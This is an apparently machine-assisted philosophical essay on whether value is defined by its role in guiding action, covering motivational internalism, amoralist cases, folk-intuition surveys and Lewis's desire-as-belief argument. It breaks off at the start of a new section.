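# Is Value Defined by Its Role in Guiding Action?

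## Holding a value, valuing something and being valuable

The theory of value is the part of philosophy that deals with what is good, how good it is, and what people mean when they call it good. Psychologists also study values, but mostly to learn what people care about and how caring motivates them. One idea connects the two fields by defining a value as whatever motivates a person by itself, guides her actions, works like a goal and organises her conduct over the years. If that is right, finding out what plays this role is largely a task for the sciences of mind. But "value" has at least three uses, and the idea is far more plausible for some than for others.

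Suppose a woman named Ruth values honesty. When she sells her car, she tells the buyer about a crack in the engine block. She is ashamed of small lies that nobody else remembers, and she thinks less of a colleague who pads his expenses. Honesty is her held value, the thing she cares about, and millions of other people can hold the same one. Her valuing of honesty is a psychological state that belongs to her alone. It began at some point in her life, and a stroke could end it. Being valuable is a property of honesty itself, if honesty has it, and does not obviously depend on Ruth.

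A person can value something that isn't valuable, such as the purity of his bloodline, and something can be valuable before anyone values it, such as an undiscovered fungus that would cure a disease. Valuing a thing also seems to differ from judging it valuable. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, describes someone who is concerned to keep her surroundings extremely clean and neat but doubts that this is of great value. Conversely, many people judge opera to be valuable but have no wish to hear any.

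Philosophers disagree about what kind of state valuing is. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, collects several of their definitions. For David Lewis, valuing something is desiring to desire it. For Michael Smith, it is believing the thing valuable, which is believing that there is a good reason in its favour. *Valuing ice cream sandwiches* notes that some others require both a judgement and a motivation, while others deny that valuing needs any judgement of value. If Smith is right, Svavarsdóttir's tidy person wants neatness but does not value it.

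### Belief, desire and final valuing

Much of this disagreement depends on the difference between belief and desire, which philosophers often explain by direction of fit. A belief should match the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world matches it. Ruth believes that the cracked engine will fail within a year. If it runs for ten, her belief is mistaken and ought to change. She also wants the buyer to know about the crack. If he does not know, nothing is wrong with her desire, and she can satisfy it by telling him. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe illustrates the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. But if the man's list has butter on it and he comes home with margarine, he has shopped wrongly, whereas if the detective wrote "butter", his record is false.

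If Ruth's valuing of honesty is a belief that honesty is good, it is supposed to match some fact about honesty, whereas if it is a desire, it aims at honest conduct. In his part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), Smith gives the usual reason for distinguishing the two, which is that believing something is so is different from wanting to do something in light of that belief. Honesty's being valuable has no direction of fit, since only states such as beliefs and desires have one.

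Final valuing is valuing something for its own sake, and instrumental valuing is valuing it for what it leads to. Ruth might care about honesty only because liars lose customers. A rough test is whether she would still mind deceiving a buyer who could never find out. The term "instrumental" is a little narrow for all non-final valuing. As Tenen points out, a baker values a cup of sugar as part of a cake, and a miner values a canary as a sign that the air is safe, but neither is quite valuing a cause for its effect.

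Final valuing is hard to distinguish from non-final valuing. Many philosophers think that people cherish an heirloom for its own sake even when they cherish it because of the grandmother who owned it, so final valuing may derive from valuing something else. A thing can also be irreplaceable to someone who does not value it for its own sake. In one of Tenen's examples, a woman loses a ring that her partner got from a grandmother. She cares about the ring only for her partner's sake, yet no other ring will do. Tenen proposes distinguishing the two kinds of valuing by why a person protects, acquires or shares the thing. In non-final valuing, she wants it to contribute to something else and takes that desire as her reason. In final valuing, she has some such desire or reason, but not in order that the thing contribute to anything further.

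The distinction between ways of valuing is separate from the distinction between ways of being valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the traditional argument about being valuable. Helping people is good because it meets their needs, meeting their needs is good because it pleases them, and this chain must end in something that is good in its own right. But a person's valuing doesn't have to end in something valued for its own sake. Tenen tentatively allows that a farmer could value himself partly for the sake of tending his fields, and value tending his fields for his own sake. This may be irrational, but a person could still value things this way.

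### Role concepts and their occupants

A role concept picks a thing out by what it does and leaves open what it is made of. The concept of a gene began as one. The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word in 1909 for whatever in the reproductive cells accounts for the inheritance of traits, and he deliberately took no position on its chemistry. For decades biologists mapped genes to places on chromosomes and predicted the results of crosses without knowing what genes were made of. In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues reported strong evidence that the hereditary material in bacteria was DNA, and biologists came to identify a gene with a stretch of DNA. That stretch is the occupant of the role. In some viruses the occupant is RNA, so one role can have different occupants in different organisms.

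In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) worked out the logic of such discoveries. In his example, a detective in a country house explains a murder by telling a long story about three people, X, Y and Z. X was the victim's partner in the gold fields, Y set a bomb in the attic, and so on. The audience learns what these names mean only from the story. If it then learns that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of nobody else, it has to conclude, without making any further decision, that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

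In symbols, let T[t] be a theory that contains the new names t, and T[x] the same theory with variables in their place. The names then have the definition

t = the one and only x such that T[x].

If investigation shows that r, and only r, satisfies T[x], it follows that t = r. Lewis's main application was to the mind. The theory there is the stock of platitudes that everyone knows about how mental states, sensations and behaviour cause one another, and the argument runs:

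- Mental state M = the occupant of causal role R (by the definition of M).
- Neural state N = the occupant of causal role R (by physiology).
- So M = N.

In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), Frank Jackson extended the approach to any theory, including the unwritten ones behind ordinary moral talk, and did not require the roles to be causal. Philosophers call the result the Canberra plan, after the city where many of its practitioners worked. The first step is to state the role, and the second is to look for whatever in the world fills it. Lewis, in *Causation As Influence*, compares the first step to analysing a job description without analysing whoever has the job.

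Jackson's extension matters a good deal for value. If the role of value is purely causal, psychology and neuroscience could in principle find what fills it on their own, but if the role includes something like being worth caring about, they would need at least an account of worth.

The method can also fail to identify anything. If nobody fits the detective's story, then on Lewis's account "X" names nobody, and the same holds if two different trios fit it equally well. A story that gets one time of day wrong can still be about Plum, because he fits it better than anyone else and fits it closely enough. Lewis later conceded that there is no settled answer to how close the fit must be, and critics press on this weakness. John Dalton thought that atoms were indivisible and indestructible, and it is not obvious how much of his theory could have been false before his word "atom" stopped referring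 to anything. Raatikainen, in *Troubles with the Canberra Plan*, objects more broadly that the formal version of the method has technical problems and the informal version makes an unclear leap. The question of how close the fit must be matters in practice for value, because some candidate is likely to meet three of the four conditions in the job description, and the method does not settle whether three is enough.

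### The four conditions

Stated loosely, with "a value" as the subject, the conditions are these.

1. Motivating by itself: a value gives the person who has it some motivation to act in its favour, without the help of a further desire.
2. Guiding action: when the person decides what to do, she treats considerations connected with the value as reasons for or against her options.
3. Being like a goal: a value sets something for her to bring about, keep up or come closer to.
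4. Organising behaviour over time: a value holds together what she does, feels and notices on many occasions, over months or years.

These claims come from different literatures. The claim about motivation belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral and evaluative judgements are. There it usually takes the form of judgement internalism, the view that judging something good necessarily brings some motivation to pursue it, perhaps only in rational people. Smith defends a version in which anyone who judges an act desirable either has some motivation to do it or is irrational.

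The idea of guiding action comes from philosophical accounts of valuing and practical reason. T. M. Scanlon, in a definition that Tenen quotes, says that to value something is to take oneself to have reasons for certain attitudes and actions towards it. Samuel Scheffler describes a disposition to treat considerations about the valued thing as reasons when deliberating. On Hugh McDonald's reading, the American pragmatist John Dewey went further and thought that valuing is primarily acting, in the form of prizing and caring for things, which leaves less of a gap between valuing and the action it guides.

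The comparison with goals has the most scattered support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008), Paul Ziff and Stephen Finlay hold that all talk of goodness is relative to some end. A good knife, for example, is good relative to cutting. *Valuation* (2025), a master's thesis at Central European University, analyses valuation as a relation between a subject, a valued object and a goal. Both accounts make a thing's value relative to a goal, which is different from the value being a goal. The stronger claim comes from social psychology, where a leading definition treats values as broad goals that serve as guiding principles in a person's life.

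Organisation over time appears in philosophy as well as in that psychological work. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, list the dispositions (tendencies to act, feel or think in certain ways) that go with valuing a romantic partnership: willingness to compromise a career, vulnerability to the partner's ups and downs, and giving weight to the partner's needs. They distinguish the view that valuing just is having enough of these dispositions from the view that it is an underlying mental state that represents the partnership as valuable and normally causes the dispositions. A man may lose nearly all of these dispositions to depression and still sincerely say that he values his partnership. He does not value it on the first view, but he may well value it on the second.

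None of these accounts includes all four conditions. Svavarsdóttir's comes closest. She describes valuing as an attitude that grounds motivational, emotional and deliberative dispositions, stable across time and circumstances. Her description covers motivation, guidance and organisation, but not goals.

### Which of the three fits the conditions

Ruth's valuing of honesty fits most of the description well, because it is a state of mind that can move her, shape her deliberation and persist for decades. The value she holds, honesty, fits the comparison with goals better, since she aims at honest dealing, not at her own state of mind. Saying that honesty guides Ruth is usually harmless shorthand for saying that her valuing of honesty guides her.

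Being valuable is harder to define by its role in guiding action. If honesty is valuable, it remains so when nobody is moved by it, and its value does not organise the life of an untroubled swindler. One response is to build motivation into the property. J. L. Mackie thought that anyone acquainted with an objective good would have to pursue it, and he concluded that there are no such goods. A less demanding theory defines the property through valuing. In *Dispositional theories of value*, his part of the 1989 symposium, Lewis (1999) holds that to be a value is to be something we are disposed to value under ideal conditions. "A value" here means a thing that is valuable, not one that somebody holds. As Lewis says, the theory connects value with motivation, but it guarantees only how we would respond in ideal conditions, and Ruth may not be in them.

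Lewis's argument about the mind can be applied to values. A value is whatever occupies the role that the four conditions describe. Ruth's settled concern not to deceive people occupies that role in her, so her concern is a value. This is a good inference if "value" means a state of valuing, but it does not follow that honesty is valuable. The same reasoning would show that the man's concern for his bloodline is a value.

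An argument from valuing to being valuable needs a further premise, and philosophers disagree about what it should be. *The Object of Interest*, a chapter of Ralph Barton Perry's Gifford Lectures, defines value as the character a thing acquires by being an object of interest. On that definition, Ruth's concern is enough to make its object valuable, and so is the bloodline man's. Lewis requires a disposition to value the thing under ideal conditions. Svavarsdóttir (2014) argues in *Having Value and Being Worth Valuing* that what has value is worth valuing, which makes the link depend on worth rather than on whether anyone actually values the thing.

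Honesty might still be valuable if everyone stopped caring about it, but that has no bearing on what Ruth's valuing is. Someone who concludes from it that values cannot be psychological states makes the same mistake in the other direction. Valuing is a state of mind, but it doesn't follow that people who act on their values are really looking after their own states of mind. Ruth tells the buyer about the crack because she cares about being honest with him, and she need not be thinking about her own psychology.

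## Whether value motivates by itself

Ruth wants to tell her buyer about the crack, and nobody has to pay or threaten her. According to the first of the four conditions, a value moves the person who has it in this way, without a further desire. Philosophers have defended several similar-sounding claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

### Four claims about motivation

In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), the American philosopher Charles Stevenson argued that any account of the word "good" must explain its "magnetism", meaning that anyone who recognises a thing as good must thereby acquire a stronger tendency to act in its favour. He used this requirement to reject definitions such as "approved of by most people", because someone could agree that most people approve of military parades and feel no pull towards them. He proposed instead that "This is good"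 means roughly "I like this; do so as well", which makes influence its main purpose. His requirement is fairly modest, because a stronger tendency may still be very weak.

In *Ethics* (1977), Mackie makes a much more demanding claim, which is about goodness itself. He says that anyone who knew an objective good would have to pursue it, whatever they wanted beforehand. His model was Plato's Form of the Good. His argument from queerness is that a property with this power over anyone who knew it would be unlike anything else in the universe, and that people could detect it only with a faculty unlike ordinary perception. Mackie also thought that ordinary moral talk presupposes such properties, so he concluded that its claims are false. An opponent can accept objective values but deny that they would have this power. Arsenic is objectively poisonous, but that fact deters only people who would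 rather not be poisoned. Some of Mackie's later defenders say that the strangeness lies in an objective demand on everyone, not in an irresistible pull, and the comparison with arsenic does not answer that version.

Judgement internalism is a claim about a state of mind, so it applies even when the judgement is false, as when a man wrongly judges the purity of his bloodline to be good. Mackie's claim does not apply to him, because there is no goodness there for him to know. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, point to everyday evidence for internalism. People expect someone who judges eating meat to be wrong to avoid it, and if she shows no inclination to, they doubt that she meant what she said. Eggers, in *The motivation argument and motivational internalism*, notes that Hume seems to have offered such observations as psychology, whereas modern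 internalists usually make a claim about the concept of moral judgement. The modern claim is harder to establish, because a person who judges without caring could still be conceivable even if a psychological law held for everyone alive.

The claim that valuing motivates is a separate one. Svavarsdóttir's tidy person doubts that neatness is of great value, so she may have made no favourable judgement to which internalism could apply, yet neatness plainly moves her. Whether valuing must motivate depends on what valuing is. If it includes motivation by definition, the claim is true but uninformative. If Smith is right that valuing something is believing it valuable, the claim is true if and only if judgement internalism is. On Lewis's account, valuing something is desiring to desire it, and a person can want to want exercise without wanting to exercise.

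These claims concern whether a value can motivate someone without a further desire. Psychologists use the term "intrinsic motivation" for something different, which is doing a task for its own sake because it is interesting or enjoyable. In a 1971 experiment, Edward Deci gave students a block puzzle, paid some of them for solving it, and measured how long they played with it when they were free to do something else. After the payments stopped, the students he had paid spent less time on the puzzle than they had at the start. Deci was comparing interest in a task with interest in a reward. In his sense, a woman who sits through tedious committee meetings because she values her town's library has no intrinsic motivation to attend them. The theory he later developed with Richard Ryan classifies motivation like hers as a form of extrinsic motivation.

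### Smith's argument from deliberation

In the 1989 symposium, Smith sets out three propositions that are each plausible and seem inconsistent when taken together.

1. Moral judgements, such as the judgement that it is right to give to famine relief, express beliefs.
2. There is some necessary connection between being in the state that such a judgement expresses and having a motivating reason to act on it, though other motives may outweigh that reason.
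3. Motivating reasons consist partly of desires.

The three propositions together imply that a certain belief is necessarily connected with a certain desire. Smith, following Hume, holds that beliefs and desires are distinct existences with no such connection between them. Without that premise, the three propositions are surprising but consistent.

Philosophers have rejected each of the three. A. J. Ayer, R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn deny that moral judgements express beliefs. Philippa Foot, Peter Railton and Scanlon deny the necessary connection, and explain the usual one by upbringing, which gives many people both moral beliefs and a desire to act on them. Mark Platts and John McDowell deny that motivation always needs a desire. Smith wants to keep all three. On his view, believing an act right is believing something about the favourable attitude one would take to it under suitable conditions,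 so desire comes into the content of the belief. (Whether a belief could itself act as a desire is a further question, on which Lewis has a formal argument.)

Smith's main evidence for the connection comes from deliberation. Suppose a man is deciding whether to spend Saturday with his mother or at a football match. He sees something desirable in each, but concludes that visiting his mother is more desirable. He reaches this conclusion in order to act on it. But suppose he could coherently add that he doesn't care whether what he does is desirable. Smith asks what further consideration could then get him to go. Adding a desire to do what is desirable doesn't help. Deliberation could supply that desire only through another judgement, that it is desirable to do what is desirable, and if the first judgement could fail to motivate him, so could this one. Smith concludes that judgements of desirability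 must already be connected with desire, or deliberation could not lead to action.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that deliberation has to supply the desire. When a chess player works out that moving her rook is best and moves it, she acts on a desire to win that she had before she analyzed the position. People might similarly bring a standing desire to act well to their practical reasoning. In that case, the argument shows only that deliberation needs some source of motivation.

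Smith answered this proposal in *The Moral Problem* (1994). When an argument changes a good person's mind about how to vote, her motivation changes too. If only a standing desire to do right explains the change, then she cares about her fellow citizens only because caring about them is right, and Smith calls that a fetish. This conclusion does not seem to follow. A daughter who is unsure whether to tell her father his diagnosis may want to do right by him, whatever that turns out to be, and she does not love him any less for it.

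Smith also limits his claim to evaluations about what to do. He needs this limit because many other evaluations do not motivate the person who makes them. The blog post *Descriptive and Evaluative Meaning* gives the example of a reluctant judge at a local competition who assesses the entries by criteria he cares little about.

### Etiquette, depression and the amoralist

In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Foot challenges the link between moral judgement and motivation by comparing morality with etiquette. A man who wants to go home should catch the noon train, but not if he stops wanting to go home. Rules of etiquette, like moral rules, do not depend on his wishes. If he receives a letter written in the third person, he should answer it in the third person, even if doing so serves none of his interests. But nobody thinks he is irrational if he replies in the first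 person, and we cannot tell from his knowing the rule whether he is inclined to follow it. Foot asks why morality should differ in either respect.

Smith grants that a person can recognise a rule of etiquette without embracing it, but he argues that people expect concern for morality to have a justification. He uses Foot's example of the citizens who defended Leningrad during the siege. They loved the city because they had grown up there, and it would be absurd for them to disapprove of a Berliner for loving Berlin. If caring about justice were equally arbitrary, it would be just as absurd to disapprove of someone who cares only for himself. Smith argues that people can make sense of that disapproval only if they think the selfish man is failing to respond to reasons that any rational creature could appreciate. Blackburn regards this as a fantasy of professional thinkers, since people can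 be selfish or malicious without reasoning badly. Smith replies that malice is itself a failure to respond to good reasons. His claim is only about how people conceive of morality, and he allows that they may be mistaken.

Etiquette is a weaker counterexample to the claim that judgements of desirability motivate. The man with the letter can know what etiquette requires without thinking that a reply in the third person would be desirable in any way. If he did think it desirable, his indifference would be much stranger.

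Michael Stocker's cases are more difficult, because the people in them do judge that something is good. In *Desiring the Bad* (1979), he observes that tiredness, illness, apathy or despair can drain a person's motivation to pursue what is good without changing her opinion that it is good. In the worst of these states, she sees all the good she could do and has no will to do it. He also describes a political figure who, as a young man, devoted himself to suffering people around the world but now cares only about his family and friends. The man knows he could still do a lot to help others but no longer wants to.

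Smith responds with his weaker version of internalism, on which a person left unmoved by her own judgement is irrational. By "irrational" he means that a perfectly rational agent's psychological processes would not suffer this kind of interference. He adds that despair and exhaustion also prevent people from drawing ordinary inferences, so it isn't arbitrary to count them as failures of rationality. Stocker had considered and rejected this answer, arguing that despair and apathy are not always irrational. Smith thinks this misses the point, because his view only requires them to be irrational when they leave a person unmoved by her own evaluations.

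This reply weakens the claim, because judging something good no longer guarantees any motivation. The claim also now depends on what rationality is. If being rational just means being motivated by one's evaluations, the claim is empty, so Smith needs an independent account of rationality. The parallel with inference gives him only limited help, because someone can lack this motivation and still reason well. A depressed accountant, for example, may be unable to face phoning her sister, even though she thinks it would be good to, and still prepare a tax return without mistakes.

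Strandberg and Björklund raise a related problem in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* Any condition the internalist adds must exclude every state of mind that can break the connection between moral judgment and motivation, and no others. Depression, addiction, apathy and psychopathy have no obvious common feature that breaks it, and simply listing them would be ad hoc. Strandberg and Björklund also mention Michael Cholbi, who argues from studies of depression that it typically leaves moral motivation intact. If he is right, Stocker's description may not fit many real patients, but a single possible case would still refute the claim that the connection is necessary.

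An amoralist makes moral judgements but is indifferent to them, without being ill. David Brink argues in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989) that people take the amoralist's question "Why should I care?" seriously, which would make no sense if amoralists were impossible. Svavarsdóttir describes one in detail in *Moral Cognitivism and Motivation* (1999). Patrick could help a politically persecuted stranger with almost no sacrifice. Virginia, who has taken real risks to help such a person, tells him he is morally obliged to help. He readily agrees but says he can't be bothered, and he shows no regret afterwards.

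Internalists usually reply that Patrick is not making a genuine moral judgement. Hare thought that such people use "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what others call wrong. Smith compares them to someone blind from birth who has learned to apply colour words reliably by some other means. Many people would hesitate to say that she has fully mastered those words. But Patrick does not seem to be reporting other people's opinions. Svavarsdóttir argues that his words and conduct have several possible explanations, including that he means what he says, and that anyone who rules this out in advance has to give a reason. Internalists cannot give internalism as the reason without arguing in a circle.

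Patrick is a good counterexample to the claim that moral judgement always motivates. He is less clearly a counterexample to the claim about desirability, because he may regard moral obligation much as Foot's letter-writer regards etiquette, as a set of requirements with no bearing on what he has reason to do. A harder case for Smith would be someone in good health who concludes that helping is the best thing he could do, all things considered, but feels no inclination to help. Such a person is hard to imagine, though that doesn't show he is impossible.

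### Explanations from how people speak

Externalists deny that judging a thing good necessarily involves caring about it, so they have to explain why judging it good without caring seems so odd. According to *Descriptive and Evaluative Meaning*, Foot points out that people often use the word "dangerous" to warn one another, but warning is not part of its meaning. An engineer can write in a report on a bridge's demolition that the bridge was dangerous, when nobody is left to warn. David McNaughton makes the same point with the example of someone who tells his fellow picnickers that there is a bull in the field. The speaker is probably also advising them to leave, but advice is not part of the sentence's meaning. Perhaps calling a thing "good" commends it in the same way, because people usually want the things the word describes.

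Finlay (2004), in *The Conversational Practicality of Value Judgement*, agrees that "good" is descriptive but thinks this explanation leaves out something important. When a stranger calls a thing good, listeners infer that he favours it without first needing to know what people like him tend to want. Finlay imagines people meeting a group whose likes and dislikes are the reverse of their own. They could still argue with the group about what is good, so the word's practical use doesn't seem to depend on shared tastes.

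His own explanation is that "good" always means good relative to some set of interests, which speakers often leave unstated. An arson investigator could say "Leaving a hot iron on a shirt is good for burning down a house" merely to state a fact. But if someone says only "Leaving a hot iron on a shirt is good", listeners assume that he favours it. Speakers can leave out the interests only when listeners can work out which ones they mean, and the most obvious ones are usually the speaker's own. Similarly, someone who says that there are two or three species of tiger conveys, without saying so, that she does not know exactly how many there are.

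This account has the advantage of also predicting when the inference will fail. Finlay imagines Jim and Mary plotting to burn their house down for the insurance money. When Jim tells Mary that the iron would be good, he expresses a desire that they share. A detective questioning him later can tell him that the iron was good but a space heater by the curtain would have been better. She doesn't want the house to burn, and everyone understands that she is speaking from his point of view. Finlay treats the amoralist the same way. Every society expects all its members to share certain concerns, so speakers rarely need to state them, and the amoralist can make accurate moral judgements relative to those concerns without having them.

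Finlay's account depends on the disputed theory that goodness is always relative to interests. It also fits conversation better than private deliberation, the subject of Smith's argument, because someone deciding how to spend their Saturday has no audience to draw inferences from what they leave out. Finlay could perhaps reply that the unstated interests in deliberation are normally the deliberator's own, since she is trying to work out what would satisfy them. That would explain why her conclusions usually motivate her, but she could still deliberate from someone else's point of view.

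### What ordinary speakers accept

Each side claims that ordinary intuitions support it, and philosophers are divided. In a survey of 102 metaethicists, 45 accepted or leaned towards internalism and 37 towards externalism. Shaun Nichols asked 26 undergraduates without philosophical training about John, a psychopathic criminal who has killed people for their money and says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. 85% of them said that John really understands that hurting others is wrong.

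Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014), in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, repeated the study word for word with 93 people on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and only 48% said so. They also thought the design was flawed because the story does not rule out some slight reluctance on John's part, readers may want to hold a murderer responsible, and understanding that something is wrong may differ from believing it.

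In their own story, Anna is choosing between two identical phones at the same price. If she takes the one on the left, $20 goes to starving children in Sudan. She classifies not taking it as "morally wrong" but has no impulse at all to take it. In the main version, Anna lacks empathy and is strikingly egoistic. The researchers varied the reason for her indifference and asked different people whether Anna "understands" or "believes" that not taking the phone is wrong. For comparison, they included a version in which she feels some motivation but gives in to a preference for the other phone's colour.

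| Anna's situation | "Understands" that it is wrong | "Believes" that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Struggles, then takes the colour she prefers | 85% | 80% |
| Listless after a personal crisis | 81% | 70% |
| Lacks empathy and is egoistic | 76% | 46% |
| Indifferent for no stated reason | 55% | 36% |
| Calls acts wrong only because most people do | 51% | 45% |

Each figure comes from a group of 33 to 88 people. The high figures for the inner struggle suggest that participants could follow the story and were not answering at random. In the version without empathy, a third group answered whether Anna "herself thinks" that it is wrong, and 49% said yes. Results of 46% and 49% are too close to an even split to show much about what most people accept. But when Björnsson and colleagues asked American college students the "believes" question, only 34% said yes.

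The differences between versions are more informative. People are more willing to say Anna has a moral belief when they know why it doesn't motivate her. Björnsson and colleagues suggest that ordinary speakers assume by default that moral judgements come with motivation, and make exceptions when there is a special explanation. Some of the differences, including the one between 46% and 36%, are too small to be strong evidence. An externalist can also accept the pattern. If moral beliefs usually motivate people, then unexplained indifference is evidence that Anna has no such belief, and a personal crisis weakens that evidence. The researchers tried to prevent this inference by stating how Anna classifies actions, but a reader may still doubt that someone who classifies an act as "morally wrong" really believes it is.

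Strandberg and Björklund had reported rather different results a year earlier. They gave 176 people, nearly all of them students, stories in Swedish about another Anna, who watches a television programme about famine and is not at all motivated to give money. They asked whether she could think she is morally required to give. In the basic story, 76% said yes. The figure was 79% when the story described her as mentally healthy, 79% when she was deeply depressed, 60% when she was apathetic and 42% when she was a psychopath. If people accepted Smith's version of internalism, they should have said yes about the depressed Anna and no about the healthy one, but the same share said yes in both cases.

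The two studies found nearly the same result for the psychopath but very different results for the person who is indifferent for no particular reason. The wording probably explains part of the difference. Readers can more easily grant that Anna could think something than that she does believe it, because "could" prompts them to supply an explanation that the story lacks. The studies also differ in that giving to famine relief takes money Anna might want for herself, whereas choosing the phone on the left requires no sacrifice.

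*In the Thick of Moral Motivation* later used four experiments to test whether the dispute is about the word "believe". It proposes that people use the word in two senses. A thin belief is just taking something to be true, and a thick belief adds some emotion, endorsement or tendency to act. In the first experiment, which adapted Stocker's politician, 60% of participants said that he believes he ought to help poor people, and 78% said that he thinks so "at least on some level". The difference was much larger for a sandwich-shop worker who has lost all motivation to be honest about his overtime. Only 17% said that he believes he ought to tell the truth, but 76% said that he thinks so on some level. The difference was smaller for a copy editor who no longer bothers to correct comma splices (65% and 87%), but it shows that the pattern isn't peculiar to morality.

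The paper goes too far in concluding that internalists are right about thick belief, externalists are right about thin belief, and their disagreement is merely verbal. The phrase "at least on some level" makes it easier to say yes, whatever sense of belief people have in mind. In the phone study, asking what Anna "herself thinks" produced almost the same figure as asking what she "believes", which suggests that the extra phrase matters more than the verb. Still, the phrase does not lead people to say yes about everyone, since only 6% said that a politician who had always served the rich thinks on some level that he ought to help the poor. Even if there are two senses of belief, internalism about thick belief is true almost by definition when thick belief includes a tendency to act. Smith and Svavarsdóttir would still disagree about whether the state that guides deliberation has to be thick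 belief.

### Motivation as the normal case

A modest version of the first condition, about valuing, survives all this. If a person values something, she has some motivation to act in its favour, without needing a further desire to produce it, unless something such as exhaustion, depression or despair interferes. When the motivation is missing, there must be an explanation of what blocked it.

Role concepts often require only that a thing normally play its role. A heart in cardiac arrest is still a heart, although it is not pumping, because pumping is what hearts normally do. Requiring value to motivate in every case would exclude too much, since even pain fails to bother some patients with brain damage. The weaker condition still excludes any state that would not move a person under any circumstances, however warmly she speaks of its object.

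Judging a thing good is less closely connected with motivation than valuing it is. The reluctant competition judge doesn't care about the criteria he applies, and nothing need have gone wrong with him. Patrick is similar. When Stocker's depressed person recovers, she wants to do good again without anyone having to persuade her or give her a new desire. Patrick is already well, and he would have to start caring about people like the stranger before he would help. So it is reasonable to say that the depressed person valued helping others all along, and that Patrick judges it to be right but does not value it.

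## Whether a belief that something is good can act as a desire

People sometimes seem to act on a belief about what is good and against everything they want. In *Desire as belief* (first published in 1988), Lewis (1999) imagines a philosophy department choosing between two candidates for a job. Neiss is affable, sensible and an old friend of one of the voters. Meane is the opposite, but a little better at philosophy. The voter reluctantly votes for Meane, because she believes that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. Lewis's anti-Humean opponents conclude that her belief moved her to act against her desires.

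Lewis follows Hume in thinking that desire moves people and belief only guides them towards what they desire. He replies that Clara does have a relevant desire, which is to hire the best candidate. It is a cold desire, without the enthusiasm she feels about working with Neiss, but cold desires can move people too. *Doing What Is Best* quotes him as using "desire" for the whole range of states that move us. This makes counterexamples to his view hard to find, but it also lets the anti-Humean agree that Clara has a cold desire and add that this desire simply is Clara's belief that hiring Meane would be good.

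On that proposal, a belief that something is good plays the role of a desire. Williams (2010) points out in *Counterfactual desire as belief* that decision theory describes what beliefs and desires each do in making action rational, but does not specify which states play those roles. Lewis used the mathematics of decision theory to argue that a belief about goodness cannot act as a desire.

### Credence and desirability

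A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainty that something is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. C(X) is a person's credence in X, and her credence in X given Y is C(X and Y) divided by C(Y). The standard rule, which decision theorists call conditionalisation, is that if she learns only Y, her new credence in X should equal her old credence in X given Y.

V(A) is the desirability of A for an agent, which measures how much she would welcome the news that A is true. In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which Lewis used, it is the average value of the possibilities in which A is true, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is if A is true. Suppose a man values a dry picnic at 0.9 and a wet one at 0.1, and his credence that it will be dry if he has the picnic is 3/4. Then the desirability of the picnic is 0.9 × 3/4 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.7.

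Let A be the proposition that Meane gets the job, and G the proposition that it would be good if Meane got the job. According to the desire-as-belief thesis, any rational person satisfies

V(A) = C(G),

and the same holds for every other proposition and the corresponding claim about its goodness. In the simplest version, things are either good or not good, with no degrees in between, and desirability runs from 0 to 1. If Clara is 70% confident that hiring Meane would be good, she desires it to degree 0.7.

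The thesis is about rational people, so a smoker who believes that quitting would be good and does not want to quit is not a counterexample. But an anti-Humean who identifies the desire with the belief needs the two to stay equally strong however a rational person changes her mind, because a state cannot differ in strength from itself. Lewis argued that some ordinary changes of mind make their strengths differ.

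### Lewis's derivation

The simpler of his two proofs comes from Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief II*, which first appeared in 1996. Besides the thesis and conditionalisation, it uses a premise that later writers call invariance: learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. Suppose Clara learns that Meane has the job. By invariance, V(A) stays the same. By the thesis, V(A) was equal to C(G) before she learned this and is equal to her new credence in G afterwards. By conditionalisation, that new credence is her old credence in G given A. So

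C(G given A) = C(G).

In other words, Clara must treat A and G as independent, so that neither is evidence about the other. She might well do so at first. Suppose she does, and her credence in each is 1/2. The dean, whom she trusts completely, then remarks that if Meane doesn't get the job, the department will be missing out on something good. Clara takes the remark to mean just "A or G". This rules out the possibility that both are false, and she divides her credence equally among the other three.

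| Possibility | Before the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane gets the job, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane doesn't get it, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane doesn't get it, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

Her credence in G has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, because G is true in two of the three remaining possibilities. But her credence in G given A is still 1/2, since G is true in one of the two possibilities in which Meane gets the job, so the equality no longer holds. According to the thesis, Clara now desires Meane's appointment to degree 2/3. If she then learned that Meane had got the job, her desire would drop to degree 1/2, which Invariance rules out.

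The trouble arises because V(A) depends only on what Clara expects if Meane gets the job, and she learned nothing about that from the dean's remark. C(G) also depends on the possibilities in which Meane doesn't get it.

A looser equation does not help much. If desire were only proportional to credence, the derivation would still yield C(G given A) = C(G), because the constant cancels. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) add that near-equality fails too, because the gap between C(G given A) and C(G) can be large. For instance, if A and G are independent and each has a credence of 1%, learning "A or G" raises C(G) to about 50% but leaves C(G given A) at 1%.

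### What "good" expresses

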